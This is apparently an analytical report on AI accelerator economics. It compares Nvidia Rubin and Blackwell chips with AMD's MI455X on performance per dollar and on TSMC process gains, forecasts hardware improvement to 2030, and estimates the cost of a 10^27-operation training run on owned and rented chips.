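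Starting from the GB200 makes the result less sensitive to exact launch dates. On Epoch AI's scale (H100 = 1), the GB200 scored 1.72 at its release in 2024 and Rubin would score about 4.2, a 2.4-fold gain in about two years, or 56% a year. Rubin therefore continues the rapid growth of the Blackwell years if only the cost of chips is counted.

GPUs made up about three-quarters of the price of a GB300 rack but only half of the price of a Rubin rack. Chip price trends used to be a reasonable guide to system cost, but they did not reflect most of the increase between these two racks. A forecast based on chip prices therefore needs a separate allowance for the rest of the rack, and that allowance should not be a fixed percentage.

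### Measured training speed

The first standard training results for Rubin came in the November round of MLPerf Training. Nvidia (2026) reported up to twice the performance of Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the GB300. That gain is well below the 3.5-fold rise in peak 8-bit speed and a little below the 2.3-fold rise in peak 4-bit speed.

CoreWeave, a cloud company, compared Rubin with the older GB200. With 256 GPUs of each kind, Rubin trained the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 to the target quality 2.7 times as fast. With 72 GPUs, it trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 7.16 minutes instead of 13.70, or 1.9 times as fast.

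These speeds can be converted into costs using SemiAnalysis's estimates of the hourly cost of owning and running each GPU. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) puts it at $3.57 for Rubin, $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200. The GB300 and GB200 figures are lower than those in SemiAnalysis's separate comparison of the two, so only the ratios between these three estimates are useful here.

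**Rubin's training gains per dollar**

| Test | Compared with | Speed | Hourly cost | Training per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's best MLPerf result | GB300 | 2.0 | 1.51 | 1.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 256 GPUs | GB200 | 2.7 | 1.94 | 1.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 72 GPUs | GB200 | 1.9 | 1.94 | 0.98 |

Training the large model costs 28% less on Rubin than on the GB200, but Rubin saves nothing on the small one. The large model is a better guide to frontier training, although frontier runs use far more than 256 GPUs. Nvidia projects a bigger gain at that scale, with Rubin training a 10-trillion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens in a month using a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 would need. That fourfold gain in speed per GPU would double the training per dollar, but Nvidia has modelled it, not measured it.

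Better software should raise Rubin's results, as it did Blackwell's. The MI455X has no MLPerf training result yet. AMD's entries in the November round used MI350-series or older chips, with at most 128 of them in one system, while Nvidia's largest entry used 10,240 GB300s, according to Hardwareluxx. Until someone publishes results from a large training run on Helios, its lead in peak speed per dollar is a poor basis for a training budget.

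### SemiAnalysis's inference tests

Rubin's gains look much larger when it runs finished models. Ibarra and colleagues' headline figure is five times the GB200's performance per dollar. They compared CoreWeave's measurements of Rubin running DeepSeek R1 with SemiAnalysis's own Blackwell benchmarks. CoreWeave tested a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified CoreWeave's numbers.

Rubin's cost advantage over Blackwell depends on how quickly each user receives an answer and on the age of the Blackwell software. A GB200 running July 2026 software cost about 1.5 times as much per token as Rubin at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and three times as much at 200 to 250 tokens per second. With 2025 software, the GB200 cost up to nearly eight times as much as Rubin, with the largest gap at 150 tokens per second. The GB300 cost five times as much as Rubin only at 300 tokens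 per second, a speed the GB300 can barely reach. For a company choosing between new Rubin and Blackwell racks, 1.5 to 3 times is the more useful range.

None of these ratios applies directly to training. Much of Rubin's inference gain comes from its memory bandwidth, which is 2.4 times the GB300's, whereas training depends more on arithmetic speed and the network between racks. Blackwell falls furthest behind when each user must receive 200 tokens per second, a requirement that training doesn't have. CoreWeave also used methods that speed up only text generation, such as drafting several tokens ahead and checking them together.

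Later inference tests support the same conclusion. Nvidia reported 2.5 to 3.7 times the GB300's performance in a standard benchmark, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a gain of more than tenfold per watt for agentic work and at most a twofold gain in training.

AMD's claims for Helios also concern inference. AMD (2026) advertises up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Rubin, but that figure relies on modelled speeds and assumed future rental prices.

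### How much of the gain comes from the node

The MI455X leads Rubin by 15% at 8 bits and 26% at 16, but these gaps don't isolate the effect of 2nm because the chips also differ in architecture, memory and packaging, and their makers set different margins. Comparing the MI455X with AMD's previous chip, the MI355X, removes the difference in maker but leaves the rest. AMD moved the compute dies from 3nm to 2nm between those two chips, while peak speed quadrupled at 8 bits and doubled at 16. Better transistors would help both precisions about equally, so the extra doubling at 8 bits must come from the design.

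Nvidia's Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the GB300 at 8 bits, nearly as large a gain as AMD's, without any 2nm silicon. N2's higher density also explains little of AMD's gain. The MI455X has about 72% more transistors than the MI355X, but N2 fits at most about 20% more logic into the same area. The rest of the increase in transistors must come from more total silicon area and the supporting dies' large jump from N6 to N3P.

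TSMC advertises lower power use as the main advantage of 2nm, but this advantage is not visible in the complete systems. A Helios rack at its maximum of 245 kilowatts provides 5.9 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt at 8 bits. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which works out to 7 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt. The comparison suggests that other design choices can outweigh a node's advantage, but it does not prove that Rubin is more efficient, because Nvidia's figure assumes its own data centre design.

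The node's effect on cost is easier to bound. AMD does not publish the size of the compute dies, but if each measured 200 mm², all eight would cost $891 at $30,000 a wafer and $594 at $20,000, a 2nm premium of about $300 per accelerator. The MI455X also has 144 GB more memory than Rubin, and that extra memory costs $2,400 at 2026 prices or $5,760 at $40 per GB. The gap between the $7.8 million Rubin rack and a $5.25 million Helios rack is about $35,000 per accelerator, more than a hundred times the wafer premium, so rack prices like these could not reveal any plausible error in the wafer price.

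### What is known about Feynman

Feynman, due after Rubin Ultra, should be Nvidia's first 2nm-class accelerator, but Nvidia has not confirmed its process. Taiwan's Commercial Times reported that it will use TSMC's A16. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tipped to be TSMC's first A16 customer, ahead of Apple* describes the process and a possible 2028 launch as reported, and the wafer price of over $30,000 as rumoured.

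There is better evidence about Feynman's architecture. In its public code, Nvidia labels Feynman sm_140, Rubin sm_107 and Blackwell sm_100. Ibarra and colleagues conclude that Feynman belongs to a completely new family, and they expect it to stack dies vertically, much as AMD does. Programmers could reuse low-level Blackwell code on Rubin, but they will have to rewrite much of it for Feynman, as they did with older code for Blackwell. Early Feynman systems may therefore run further below their peak speed than early Rubin systems.

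These changes matter more to a cost forecast than the rumoured wafer price. Even at $45,000 a wafer, two 800 mm² dies would cost about $2,300, or 4% of the estimated price of a Rubin GPU. Stacked dies could cost more than that if packaging yields were poor, and a slow software transition could cancel the first year's gain in training per dollar.

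## Forecasting performance per dollar to 2030

Projecting each source of past gains separately gives a better forecast to 2030 than extending the past growth rate of 32–49% a year, because some of those sources cannot last. Designers can halve the bits used for each number only a few more times, and sellers can cut prices only until their profit margins are gone. TSMC has also said what improvements it expects from its next processes, so part of the gain over the next four years can already be estimated.

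### What drove the gains from the H100 to Rubin

The sources of improvement are fairly easy to separate in Nvidia's recent chips. TrendForce reports that the H100 and the GB300 both use 4nm-class processes, so almost none of the gain between them came from a new node. Rubin then moved to 3nm and kept the same number of large dies as the GB300.

From the H100 to the GB300, peak speed in TPP (operations per second times bits per number) rose 3.8-fold. Silicon area accounts for a factor of 2, because the GB300 has two dies, each about the size of the H100's single die. Speed at 16 bits rose 2.5-fold, which leaves a factor of 1.26 for other design changes, such as higher clock speeds. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from 4-bit arithmetic, because the GB300 performs six times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 16, but each operation counts for only a quarter as much in TPP.

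From the GB300 to Rubin, TPP rose 2.3-fold. Speed at 16 bits rose 1.6-fold, almost exactly as much as the number of transistors. TSMC similarly claims that N3E fits about 1.6 times as much logic in a given area as N5, the family that includes its 4nm processes. The remaining factor of 1.46 in TPP again comes from low precision, since Rubin runs nearly nine times as fast at 4 bits as at 16.

**Estimated sources of Nvidia's gains, as multiples**

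| Source | H100 to GB300 | GB300 to Rubin | H100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| More silicon per package | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Denser transistors from a new node | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Other design changes | 1.26 | 1.0 | 1.26 |
| Faster low-precision arithmetic | 1.5 | 1.46 | 2.2 |
| Peak speed (TPP) | 3.8 | 2.3 | 8.8 |
| Chip price | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| TPP per dollar | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.2 |

On a logarithmic scale, low precision accounted for just over a third of the total gain in TPP, extra silicon for just under a third, and the new node for about a fifth.

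Extra silicon helps much less per dollar because the buyer pays for it. The GB300 has twice the H100's silicon at 1.6 times the price, so the second die alone would have raised TPP per dollar by only about 24%.

Energy efficiency has no separate row because its effect comes through the factors in the other rows. A package can shed only so much heat, so designers can add circuits or raise the clock speed only if each operation uses less energy or the cooling improves.

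It is uncertain whether changes in profit margins will raise or lower performance per dollar. The GB300 sells for about five times its estimated component cost. Rubin's estimated price is about six times its component cost if HBM4 is at its 2026 average price, but 3.7 times if HBM4 costs $32 per GB.

### What TSMC's next nodes offer

Nvidia should next change process with Feynman, reportedly to A16. Tom's Hardware gives TSMC's targets for A16 in *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) and for N2 in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* (2025). The figures for N2P and A14 come directly from TSMC.

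**TSMC's claimed gains by process**

| Process | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3E | N5 | About +20% | Over −30% | 1.6× (logic) | 2022 for the first N3 version |
| N2 | N3E | +10–15% | −25–30% | 1.15× (chip) | Late 2025 |
| N2P | N3E | +18% | −36% | 1.15× (chip) | 2026 |
| A16 | N2P | +8–10% | −15–20% | 1.07–1.10× (chip) | 2027 |
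| A14 | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | Close to 1.2× (chip) | 2028 |
| A12 | A16 | Not published | Not published | Not published | 2029 |

TSMC's "chip density" figure assumes a chip that is 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analogue circuits. A chip with a larger share of logic would gain more density.

TSMC's Kevin Zhang said in April that A16 would be ready in 2026 but that volume production would begin in 2027, to fit customers' product schedules. In November, IT之家 reported that production would start around the end of 2026, with the first chips about a year later. Either date would allow Nvidia to launch Feynman in 2028.

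A12 matters for 2030 because it combines A14's smaller transistors with backside power for AI chips. Tom's Hardware expects it to improve on A16 about as much as A14 improves on N2. If so, the gains from Rubin's process to A12 multiply as follows:

- density: 1.15 × 1.07–1.10 × 1.2 ≈ 1.5
- speed: 1.18 × 1.08–1.10 × 1.10–1.15 ≈ 1.4–1.5
- arithmetic per unit of silicon area: about 2.1–2.3

This is a little generous because Rubin reportedly uses N3P, which is slightly better than the N3E in TSMC's comparisons. The chip would also draw about 50% more power, because it would have 1.5 times as many circuits, each using as much power as before.

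More expensive wafers would offset only a small part of the gain. Raising the wafer price from $20,000 to $45,000 would add about $1,600 to the component cost of an accelerator with two large dies. At a 72% margin, this would add about $5,800 to its price, or 11% of Rubin's estimated price. New processes could therefore increase performance per dollar about 1.9- to 2.3-fold by 2030, or 17–23% a year, if A12 accelerators are on sale by then and other costs stay the same. If A16 is still the best available process, the gain would be only about 1.6-fold before any price increase.

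### What larger packages add

TSMC can keep adding silicon to each accelerator. It already makes CoWoS packages 5.5 times the reticle limit with a yield above 98%, according to 聯合新聞網, and plans a version 14 times that limit in 2028 with room for up to 20 HBM stacks. For 2029 it plans a system 40 times the limit.

Four dies cost twice as much as two, so the main saving comes from sharing network connections, circuit boards and host processors among more silicon. Those parts make up about half the price of a Rubin rack, so the saving could be useful. But it is not assured, because a Rubin Ultra rack with twice as many accelerators reportedly costs well over twice as much.

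A better packaging yield would lower costs more directly. If 98% of finished accelerators worked instead of the 80% assumed in the cost estimates above, a Rubin-type chip with memory at $32 per GB would cost about $12,400 to produce instead of $14,800. However, TSMC's figure may cover only its own packaging step, and some packages could still fail later tests.

### Why memory and data movement lag behind arithmetic

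A smaller transistor needs less charge to switch, so arithmetic uses less energy on a new node. The energy needed to send data over a wire depends mainly on the wire's length, and data still has to travel about as far across a large die or package. On-chip memory (SRAM) is hard to shrink because each cell needs closely matched transistors, and random differences between transistors matter more as the transistors get smaller.

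*The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) summarises how unequal the gains from 45nm to 7nm were, using a 2021 study that drew on three generations of Google's AI chips.

**Fall in energy use from 45nm to 7nm**

| Operation | Times less energy |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2.1–4.3 |
| Reading a small block of on-chip memory | 1.3–2.4 |
| Sending data along a wire, per unit of length | Under 2 |
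| Reaching external memory through a conventional interface | No improvement |

Manohararajah and Thangarasa are promoting a chip that keeps a whole model on one die, so they have an interest in stressing the cost of moving data. But the measurements predate their company's design, and the slow shrinking of TSMC's on-chip memory also supports their argument.

A14's on-chip memory will be 28% denser than N2's, a much larger gain than in the two previous steps, and will provide 38% more bandwidth per unit of area, according to Hardwareluxx. AI accelerators would benefit from these gains through A12. External memory bandwidth will probably still grow more slowly than computing power. Hardwareluxx's *TSMC Europe OIP 2026* (2026) reports that TSMC expects its packaging and stacking methods to allow 87 times as much computing power over five years but only 34 times as much HBM bandwidth. Each operation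 would then have about 40% as much HBM bandwidth as today.

Training can tolerate some of that decline, but if utilisation falls, work done per dollar will grow more slowly than peak speed per dollar. HBM can also improve independently of the logic process. Memory bandwidth rose 2.4-fold from the GB300 to Rubin, slightly more than 4-bit speed did.

### How much lower precision can go

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, a 3-bit number 8 and a 2-bit number 4. Chips extend the range by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale factor. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale, so each effectively takes up 4.5 bits. With the same scale, a 2-bit format would take up 2.5 bits per number. Going from 4-bit to 2-bit numbers would therefore reduce the data by 44% and increase rounding errors.

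The arithmetic circuits also shrink by less than half because the chip must add many products without losing small ones. The 8-bit circuit that Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured adds its products at 16 bits, and its adders would not become much smaller if only the inputs shrank. Both limits support Epoch AI's view that the gains from lower precision are nearly exhausted. Lower precision provided the largest share of the gain from the H100 to Rubin, so without another such source, growth in TPP will probably slow.

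Training a model at 4 bits is harder than running a finished one at 4 bits, because the corrections made during training vary widely in size and the chip can round small ones to zero. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, mostly at 4 bits. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for a version trained at 8 bits. Nvidia kept some sensitive layers at higher precision and rounded some values up or down at random so that the errors would tend to cancel. The result is encouraging, but frontier models are far larger.

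A developer that trains at 8 bits could therefore still gain from existing hardware. Moving a whole run to 4 bits would double Rubin's peak speed, equivalent to growth of 19% a year over four years. This gain would not appear in TPP, so a forecaster should include it when estimating the cost of a particular training run rather than in the hardware's growth rate.

### What a power saving is worth

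Recent processes have improved energy efficiency more than speed. Hardwareluxx's *Advanced Silicon, Stacking und Packaging* uses TSMC's figures to put the combined gains from 7nm to A14 at 4.2 times the efficiency but only 1.8 times the speed at equal power, and notes that the efficiency gains are slowing.

Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips grows roughly 40% a year, but also says that it doubles about every 2.7 years, or 29% a year. Its example supports the lower rate, since Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year. TSMC expects logic for AI and similar chips to become 2.3 times as efficient from N3P to A12, which would be 23% a year if A12 accelerators arrived four years after Rubin.

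The value of a power saving depends on whether the buyer can get more electricity. By Nvidia's figures, one megawatt supports 400 Rubin GPUs, and Morgan Stanley estimates that each costs about $108,000 as part of a rack. The next table applies the largest gains that TSMC claims for A16, one at a time. The denser chip has 10% more circuits, so it is 10% faster and uses 10% more power. For simplicity, the data centre's total power use scales with the accelerators' power use, and the price per accelerator stays the same.

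**What one megawatt can support**

| Chip | Accelerators | Peak speed at 8 bits | Cost of racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 400 | 7.0 exaFLOP/s | $43.2 million |
| 10% denser | 364 | 7.0 exaFLOP/s | $39.3 million |
| 20% less power | 500 | 8.75 exaFLOP/s | $54.0 million |

The denser chip saves $3.9 million but does no more work per megawatt. The more efficient chip does 25% more work for 25% more money, so its performance per dollar is unchanged. If electricity is plentiful, the buyer would prefer the denser chip.

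If the site can't get another megawatt, the more efficient chip lets the owner run 100 more accelerators. The denser chip saves about $790,000 a year when the savings are spread over five years. The extra accelerators earn more than that if each makes over $0.90 an hour after all costs. At $2 an hour, they would earn $1.75 million a year. For a developer racing to train a larger model, the additional computing power may be worth more than any rental profit.

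Scarce electricity doesn't guarantee that customers will choose A16. In October, analysts asked TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, whether the scarcity would speed up the adoption of backside power. Wei replied that the choice depends on the product and that only some AI accelerators may use backside power, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍*.

### Published growth rates and limits

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, assumed that chips would improve 1.35-fold a year. The forecast supports *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean took the rate from an older Epoch AI trend and checked it against rumours about Rubin, which he expected to be six times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits with 2.4 times the silicon. Performance per unit of area would then rise 2.5-fold over three years, or about 1.35-fold a year.

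Rubin is four times as fast at 16 bits with about twice the silicon, so 16-bit performance per unit of area grew only 1.26-fold a year, but the gain in TPP was 1.64-fold a year. Dean's forecast was too high for a developer training at 16 bits and too low for one that can use 4 bits.

Dean separately forecasts that the total cost of one H100-equivalent will fall from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027, or 1.35-fold a year. This matches the rate of gain per unit of area, even though newer silicon costs more. A Rubin rack at $7.8 million costs about $12,000 per H100-equivalent measured by TPP and $27,000 at 16 bits, excluding the building and electricity. Dean's figure for 2026 was $20,000, roughly midway between the two.

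Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes a ceiling on hardware. It starts from about 10^18 FLOP per year for each dollar of hardware, based on the H100, and sets a default maximum of 10^23. The maximum comes from an estimate of how efficient conventional chips could become:

- energy limit: 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule at 4 bits
- electricity at $0.01 per kilowatt-hour: 3.6 × 10^8 joules per dollar
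- the two multiplied together and rounded down: 10^24 FLOP per dollar
- spread over a ten-year life: 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar

The model's ceiling ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 because something other than energy might limit progress first. The default also compares a 16-bit starting point with a 4-bit limit. *GATE* puts the 16-bit energy limit at about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, which would lower the ceiling to roughly 10^22 and reduce the possible improvement from 100,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

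Growth in *GATE* slows gradually as hardware approaches the ceiling:

growth rate = unconstrained rate × (log ceiling − log current level) ÷ (log ceiling − log starting level)

The default ceiling reduces the gain over four years from 4.9-fold to 4.4-fold, assuming growth would otherwise be a steady 49% a year. The lowest ceiling, 10^21, reduces it to 4.2-fold. Such physical limits therefore have little effect on a forecast to 2030. At 4-bit precision, Rubin delivers about 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, based on its share of the data centre's power, which is roughly 1/350 of the estimated energy limit.

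Hobbhahn and Besiroglu forecast a much closer limit in *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022). They modelled how far transistors could shrink and expected GPUs to level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s for 32-bit arithmetic. The H100 already ran at about 6.6 × 10^13. Since then, most gains have come from extra dies and narrower number formats. Rubin's 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 4 bits is 35 times the top of the forecast range. This doesn't refute the forecast, which was about 32-bit speed, but the limit on transistor shrinking was a poor guide to overall performance.

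### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios below use constant 2026 dollars and start from Rubin at $55,000, which provides 318 petaFLOP/s of peak 8-bit speed per million dollars of chips.

**Performance per dollar relative to 2026**

| Growth per year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | PetaFLOP/s per $1 million in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 660 |
| 1.35-fold | 1.35 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1,060 |
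| 1.49-fold | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 1,570 |

New processes could almost alone raise performance per dollar **1.2-fold a year**, provided that A12 accelerators are on sale by 2030. This rate would also be consistent with further design gains partly offset by expensive memory. Nvidia's margin could stay near today's level.

For performance per dollar to grow **1.35-fold a year**, buyers would need another 1.6-fold gain on top of what new processes provide. A fall in Nvidia's gross margin from 72% to 60% would provide a 1.43-fold gain, and design improvements of 12% over four years would provide the rest. If memory became cheaper or packaging yields improved, the margin would not have to fall as far.

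**Growth of 1.49-fold a year** would require the additional gain to be 2.4-fold. Even with a 60% margin, design would have to contribute a factor of nearly 1.7, compared with 1.26 from the H100 to Rubin. Stacking dies vertically might provide some of that contribution by shortening the distance that data travels. Electricity would also become a more serious constraint, because if chips became only 2.3 times as efficient, the same spending on chips would require about twice as much power in 2030 as in 2026.

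The middle rate is the best central assumption for chips at market prices. Complete racks may stay closer to the low rate for a while, since Rubin's rack provided only about 1.2 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar as the GB300's. A company that designs its own chips could beat both rates by avoiding Nvidia's margin, but it can make that saving only once. Switching to such chips would also inflate Epoch AI's quarterly average, which would have been 2.5 times as high at the end of 2025 if all spending had gone to chips as cheap as Google's TPU v6e.

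The first useful signs should come in 2027. HBM contracts above $32 per GB and a recovery in Nvidia's margin towards 75% would make the low scenario more likely. A margin below 70%, or low prices for the TPUs and Trainium chips that Google and Amazon sell to outside buyers, would make the higher scenarios more likely. A delay to A16's volume production would postpone the largest gain TSMC has announced.

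Feynman will be the clearest test. If Nvidia launches it in late 2028 at Rubin's inflation-adjusted price, it would need a 4-bit speed of about 50 petaFLOP/s to match the low scenario, 64 for the middle one and 78 for the high one. At $80,000, it would need about 73, 93 and 113 petaFLOP/s respectively. A large gain in 4-bit speed without a similar gain in 16-bit speed would mean that Nvidia was still relying on low precision.

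## Costing a frontier training run on 2nm-class chips

A training run of 10^27 operations would use up about $120 million worth of hardware on accelerators like AMD's MI455X, or about $170 million including the building, electricity and staff. If a 2nm wafer costs 50% more than a 3nm one, the hardware cost rises by only 0.6% to 2.2%. Assumptions about precision, utilisation and hardware lifetime affect the estimate far more.

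### From operations to dollars

The calculation has two steps:

chip-hours = total operations ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

cost of the run = chip-hours × cost per chip-hour

Denain and Wu (2026) use this formula in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, with rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for older Nvidia chips. A developer that owns its chips has to calculate the hourly cost by adding up its separate expenses.

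AMD rates the MI455X at a peak of 20.1 petaFLOP/s at 8-bit precision. At 35% utilisation, each chip performs about 7 × 10^15 operations per second, so a training run of 10^27 operations would take 39.5 million chip-hours. About 18,300 chips, or 254 Helios racks, would finish the run in 90 days.

The example uses a system price of $108,000 per chip, which is Morgan Stanley's estimate for a Rubin rack divided by its 72 GPUs. The less certain price reported for a Helios rack works out at about $73,000 per chip. Spread over four years (35,040 hours), $108,000 is $3.08 an hour. At that rate, the hardware for the run costs $122 million, or $82 million at the Helios price.

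The other costs in the next table are based on round-number assumptions. The network between racks adds 10% to the system price. The building costs $12 million per megawatt and lasts 15 years. Each chip needs 4.1 kilowatts, including its share of the rack and 20% for cooling, and electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. Repairs and staff cost 2% of the system price a year.

**Cost of 10^27 operations at 8 bits on MI455X-class chips**

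| Item | Cost per chip-hour | Cost of the run (million) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and racks | $3.08 | $121.7 |
| Network between racks | $0.31 | $12.2 |
| Building | $0.37 | $14.7 |
| Electricity | $0.33 | $12.9 |
| Repairs and staff | $0.25 | $9.7 |
| Total | $4.34 | $171.2 |

SemiAnalysis's figure of $3.57 an hour for owning and running a Rubin GPU would give a total of $141 million. The table's assumptions give $3.66 an hour with a five-year life instead of four, so a longer life is one possible reason for the difference. The table leaves out interest, which would add about $19 million at 8% a year on an average of half the purchase price.

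### Where estimates go wrong

The 18,300 chips would cost nearly $2 billion to buy. The run's share of that hardware cost is one-sixteenth, because it occupies the chips for only 90 days out of four years. The full $2 billion still helps show who could attempt such a run, since someone has to pay for the cluster before training starts.

Precision causes the next largest error. The MI455X runs a quarter as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so the same 10^27 operations at 16 bits would need four times as many chip-hours and $489 million of hardware. Many developers don't say which precision they used. Of the models Denain and Wu examined, only MiniMax-M2's developer reported training at 8 bits. The utilisation figure also has to be for the same precision as the peak speed. A run that reaches 40% of a chip's 16-bit peak will usually reach a smaller share of its 8-bit peak, because the network and memory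 don't speed up when the arithmetic does.

Utilisation is generally lower in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and learns from the graded results, so the chips spend much of their time generating answers, which leaves much of their arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, although their appendix gives 1–10% for the latter. The low end of the pretraining range partly reflects the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips.

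Suppose that 30% of the operations in the example are reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest run at 35%. A simple weighted average gives 27.5%, but that is wrong because the slow stage takes up more of the time. The correct calculation adds the hours for each stage:

0.7 ÷ 0.35 + 0.3 ÷ 0.10 = 5, compared with 1 ÷ 0.35 = 2.86 for a run entirely at 35%

The run takes 75% more chip-hours, and the effective utilisation is 20%. Its hardware cost rises to $213 million.

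Failures also waste paid hours. When a chip or network link fails, the developer usually has to restart from a saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since it was saved. Losing 10% of the hours this way raises the hardware cost by 11%, to $135 million. Some published utilisation figures cover only the time when the run was working, but others include interruptions, and adding an allowance for failures to those would count the lost time twice.

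The hardware cost of a run also depends on the depreciation schedule. Equal charges over four years imply that a chip is worth as much in its last year as in its first. If new chips offer 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year, the value of an old chip's output should fall by about 26% a year. The first year would then account for 37% of the value produced over four years. On that basis, the hardware cost of a run on brand-new chips should be $181 million instead of $122 million.

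### What the wafer price adds

The $108,000 system price is an estimate for Rubin, reportedly a 3nm chip, so it does not include the cost of 2nm wafers. For an accelerator with two 800 mm² dies, raising the wafer price from $20,000 to $30,000 adds about $650 to the component cost after packaging losses. If the seller raises its price by only that amount, the run's hardware cost rises by $0.7 million, or 0.6%. If the seller keeps a 72% margin, the hardware cost rises by $2.6 million, or 2.2%. These figures probably overstate the effect for the MI455X, whose small dies waste less silicon. The 18% speed gain that TSMC advertises for N2P would more than offset even the larger increase.

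The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, ranked by each assumption's largest effect. Memory costs are for the MI455X's 432 GB. For memory and wafers, the first figure uses the same-dollars rule and the second uses the same-percentage rule.

**Effect of each assumption on the $122 million hardware cost**

| Assumption | Starting value | Alternative | Hardware cost (million) | Change |
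|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 8 bits | 16 bits | $489 | +302% |
| Utilisation | 35% | 20%, 50% | $213, $85 | +75%, −30% |
| Useful life | 4 years | 3 years, 6 years | $162, $81 | +33%, −33% |
| System price per chip | $108,000 | $73,000, $126,000 | $82, $142 | −32%, +17% |
| HBM price per GB | $16.40 | $32 | $131, $156 | +8%, +28% |
| Chip designer's gross margin | 72% | 60% | $103 | −15% |
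| Hours lost to failures | 0% | 10% | $135 | +11% |
| Wafer price | $20,000 | $30,000 | $122.4, $124.3 | +0.6%, +2.2% |

The alternatives are not equally likely, so the ranking is only a guide. A developer knows its own precision and utilisation, so it would care more about memory prices and the useful life of the chips. An outsider usually knows none of these. But no plausible change in the alternatives would move the wafer price much higher in the ranking. Even at $45,000 a wafer, the increase would be 1.5% under the same-dollars rule and 5.4% under the same-percentage rule.

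### Renting the chips instead

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so what they pay includes the owner's profit. Market rents in 2026 also depend on the date and the index used. Rents for most Nvidia chips fell early in the year, with the H100 and B200 dropping to about 23% below their January level, according to the Russian trade report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). Rents began to recover in April and May.

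By October, the H100 cost 35% more to rent than in January, the B200 120% more and the H200 160% more, according to figures from the venture capital firm a16z in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the A100, released in 2020, cost slightly more. A Russian report, *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), gives dollar prices from the data firm Silicon Data. The H100 rented for just under $2 an hour at the start of the year and nearly $3 in August, while the B200 went from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80.

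Advertised rental prices are higher than the prices renters pay. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions, but the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The indices differ even more for newer chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put implied prices in late November at $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300, the GPU in GB300 systems. Both are well above other measures.

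**Cost of 10^27 operations at 8 bits and 35% utilisation**

| Chips | Cost per hour | Chip-hours (million) | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI455X-class, owned | $4.34 | 39.5 | $171 million |
| GB300, owned | $2.65 | 159 | $421 million |
| H100, rented at the transaction price | $2.74 | 401 | $1.1 billion |
| H100, rented at the advertised price | $3.53 | 401 | $1.4 billion |
| B300, rented at the implied price | $10.85 | 159 | $1.7 billion |

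The cost of an owned GB300 comes from SemiAnalysis. At the implied rent, a developer would pay about four times that cost for a B300, which is nearly the same chip. Renting a B300 would also cost more per operation than renting an H100, even though the B300 is a much better chip. Most renters at that price are probably running finished models, a task in which the B300's advantage is much larger.

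Large developers don't usually pay these market rates. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. When demand exceeded that capacity in the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at significantly higher prices. Pricing a long-planned training run at the November market rent would therefore overstate what the developer paid. But the market rent measures what the developer gives up by training. If MI455X-class chips could earn $10 an hour from other customers, the example run would cost their owner $395 million in lost rent, regardless of the cost recorded in its accounts.

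### Why old chips can gain value

A chip normally loses value when a better one arrives, because customers won't pay more for the old chip than the same work would cost on the new one. An H100 does about 40% as much 8-bit arithmetic as a GB300. If the GB300 rents for $5 an hour, an H100 is worth about $2 an hour for work limited by arithmetic. If a shortage pushes the GB300's rent to $10.85, the same H100 could rent for up to about $4.30.

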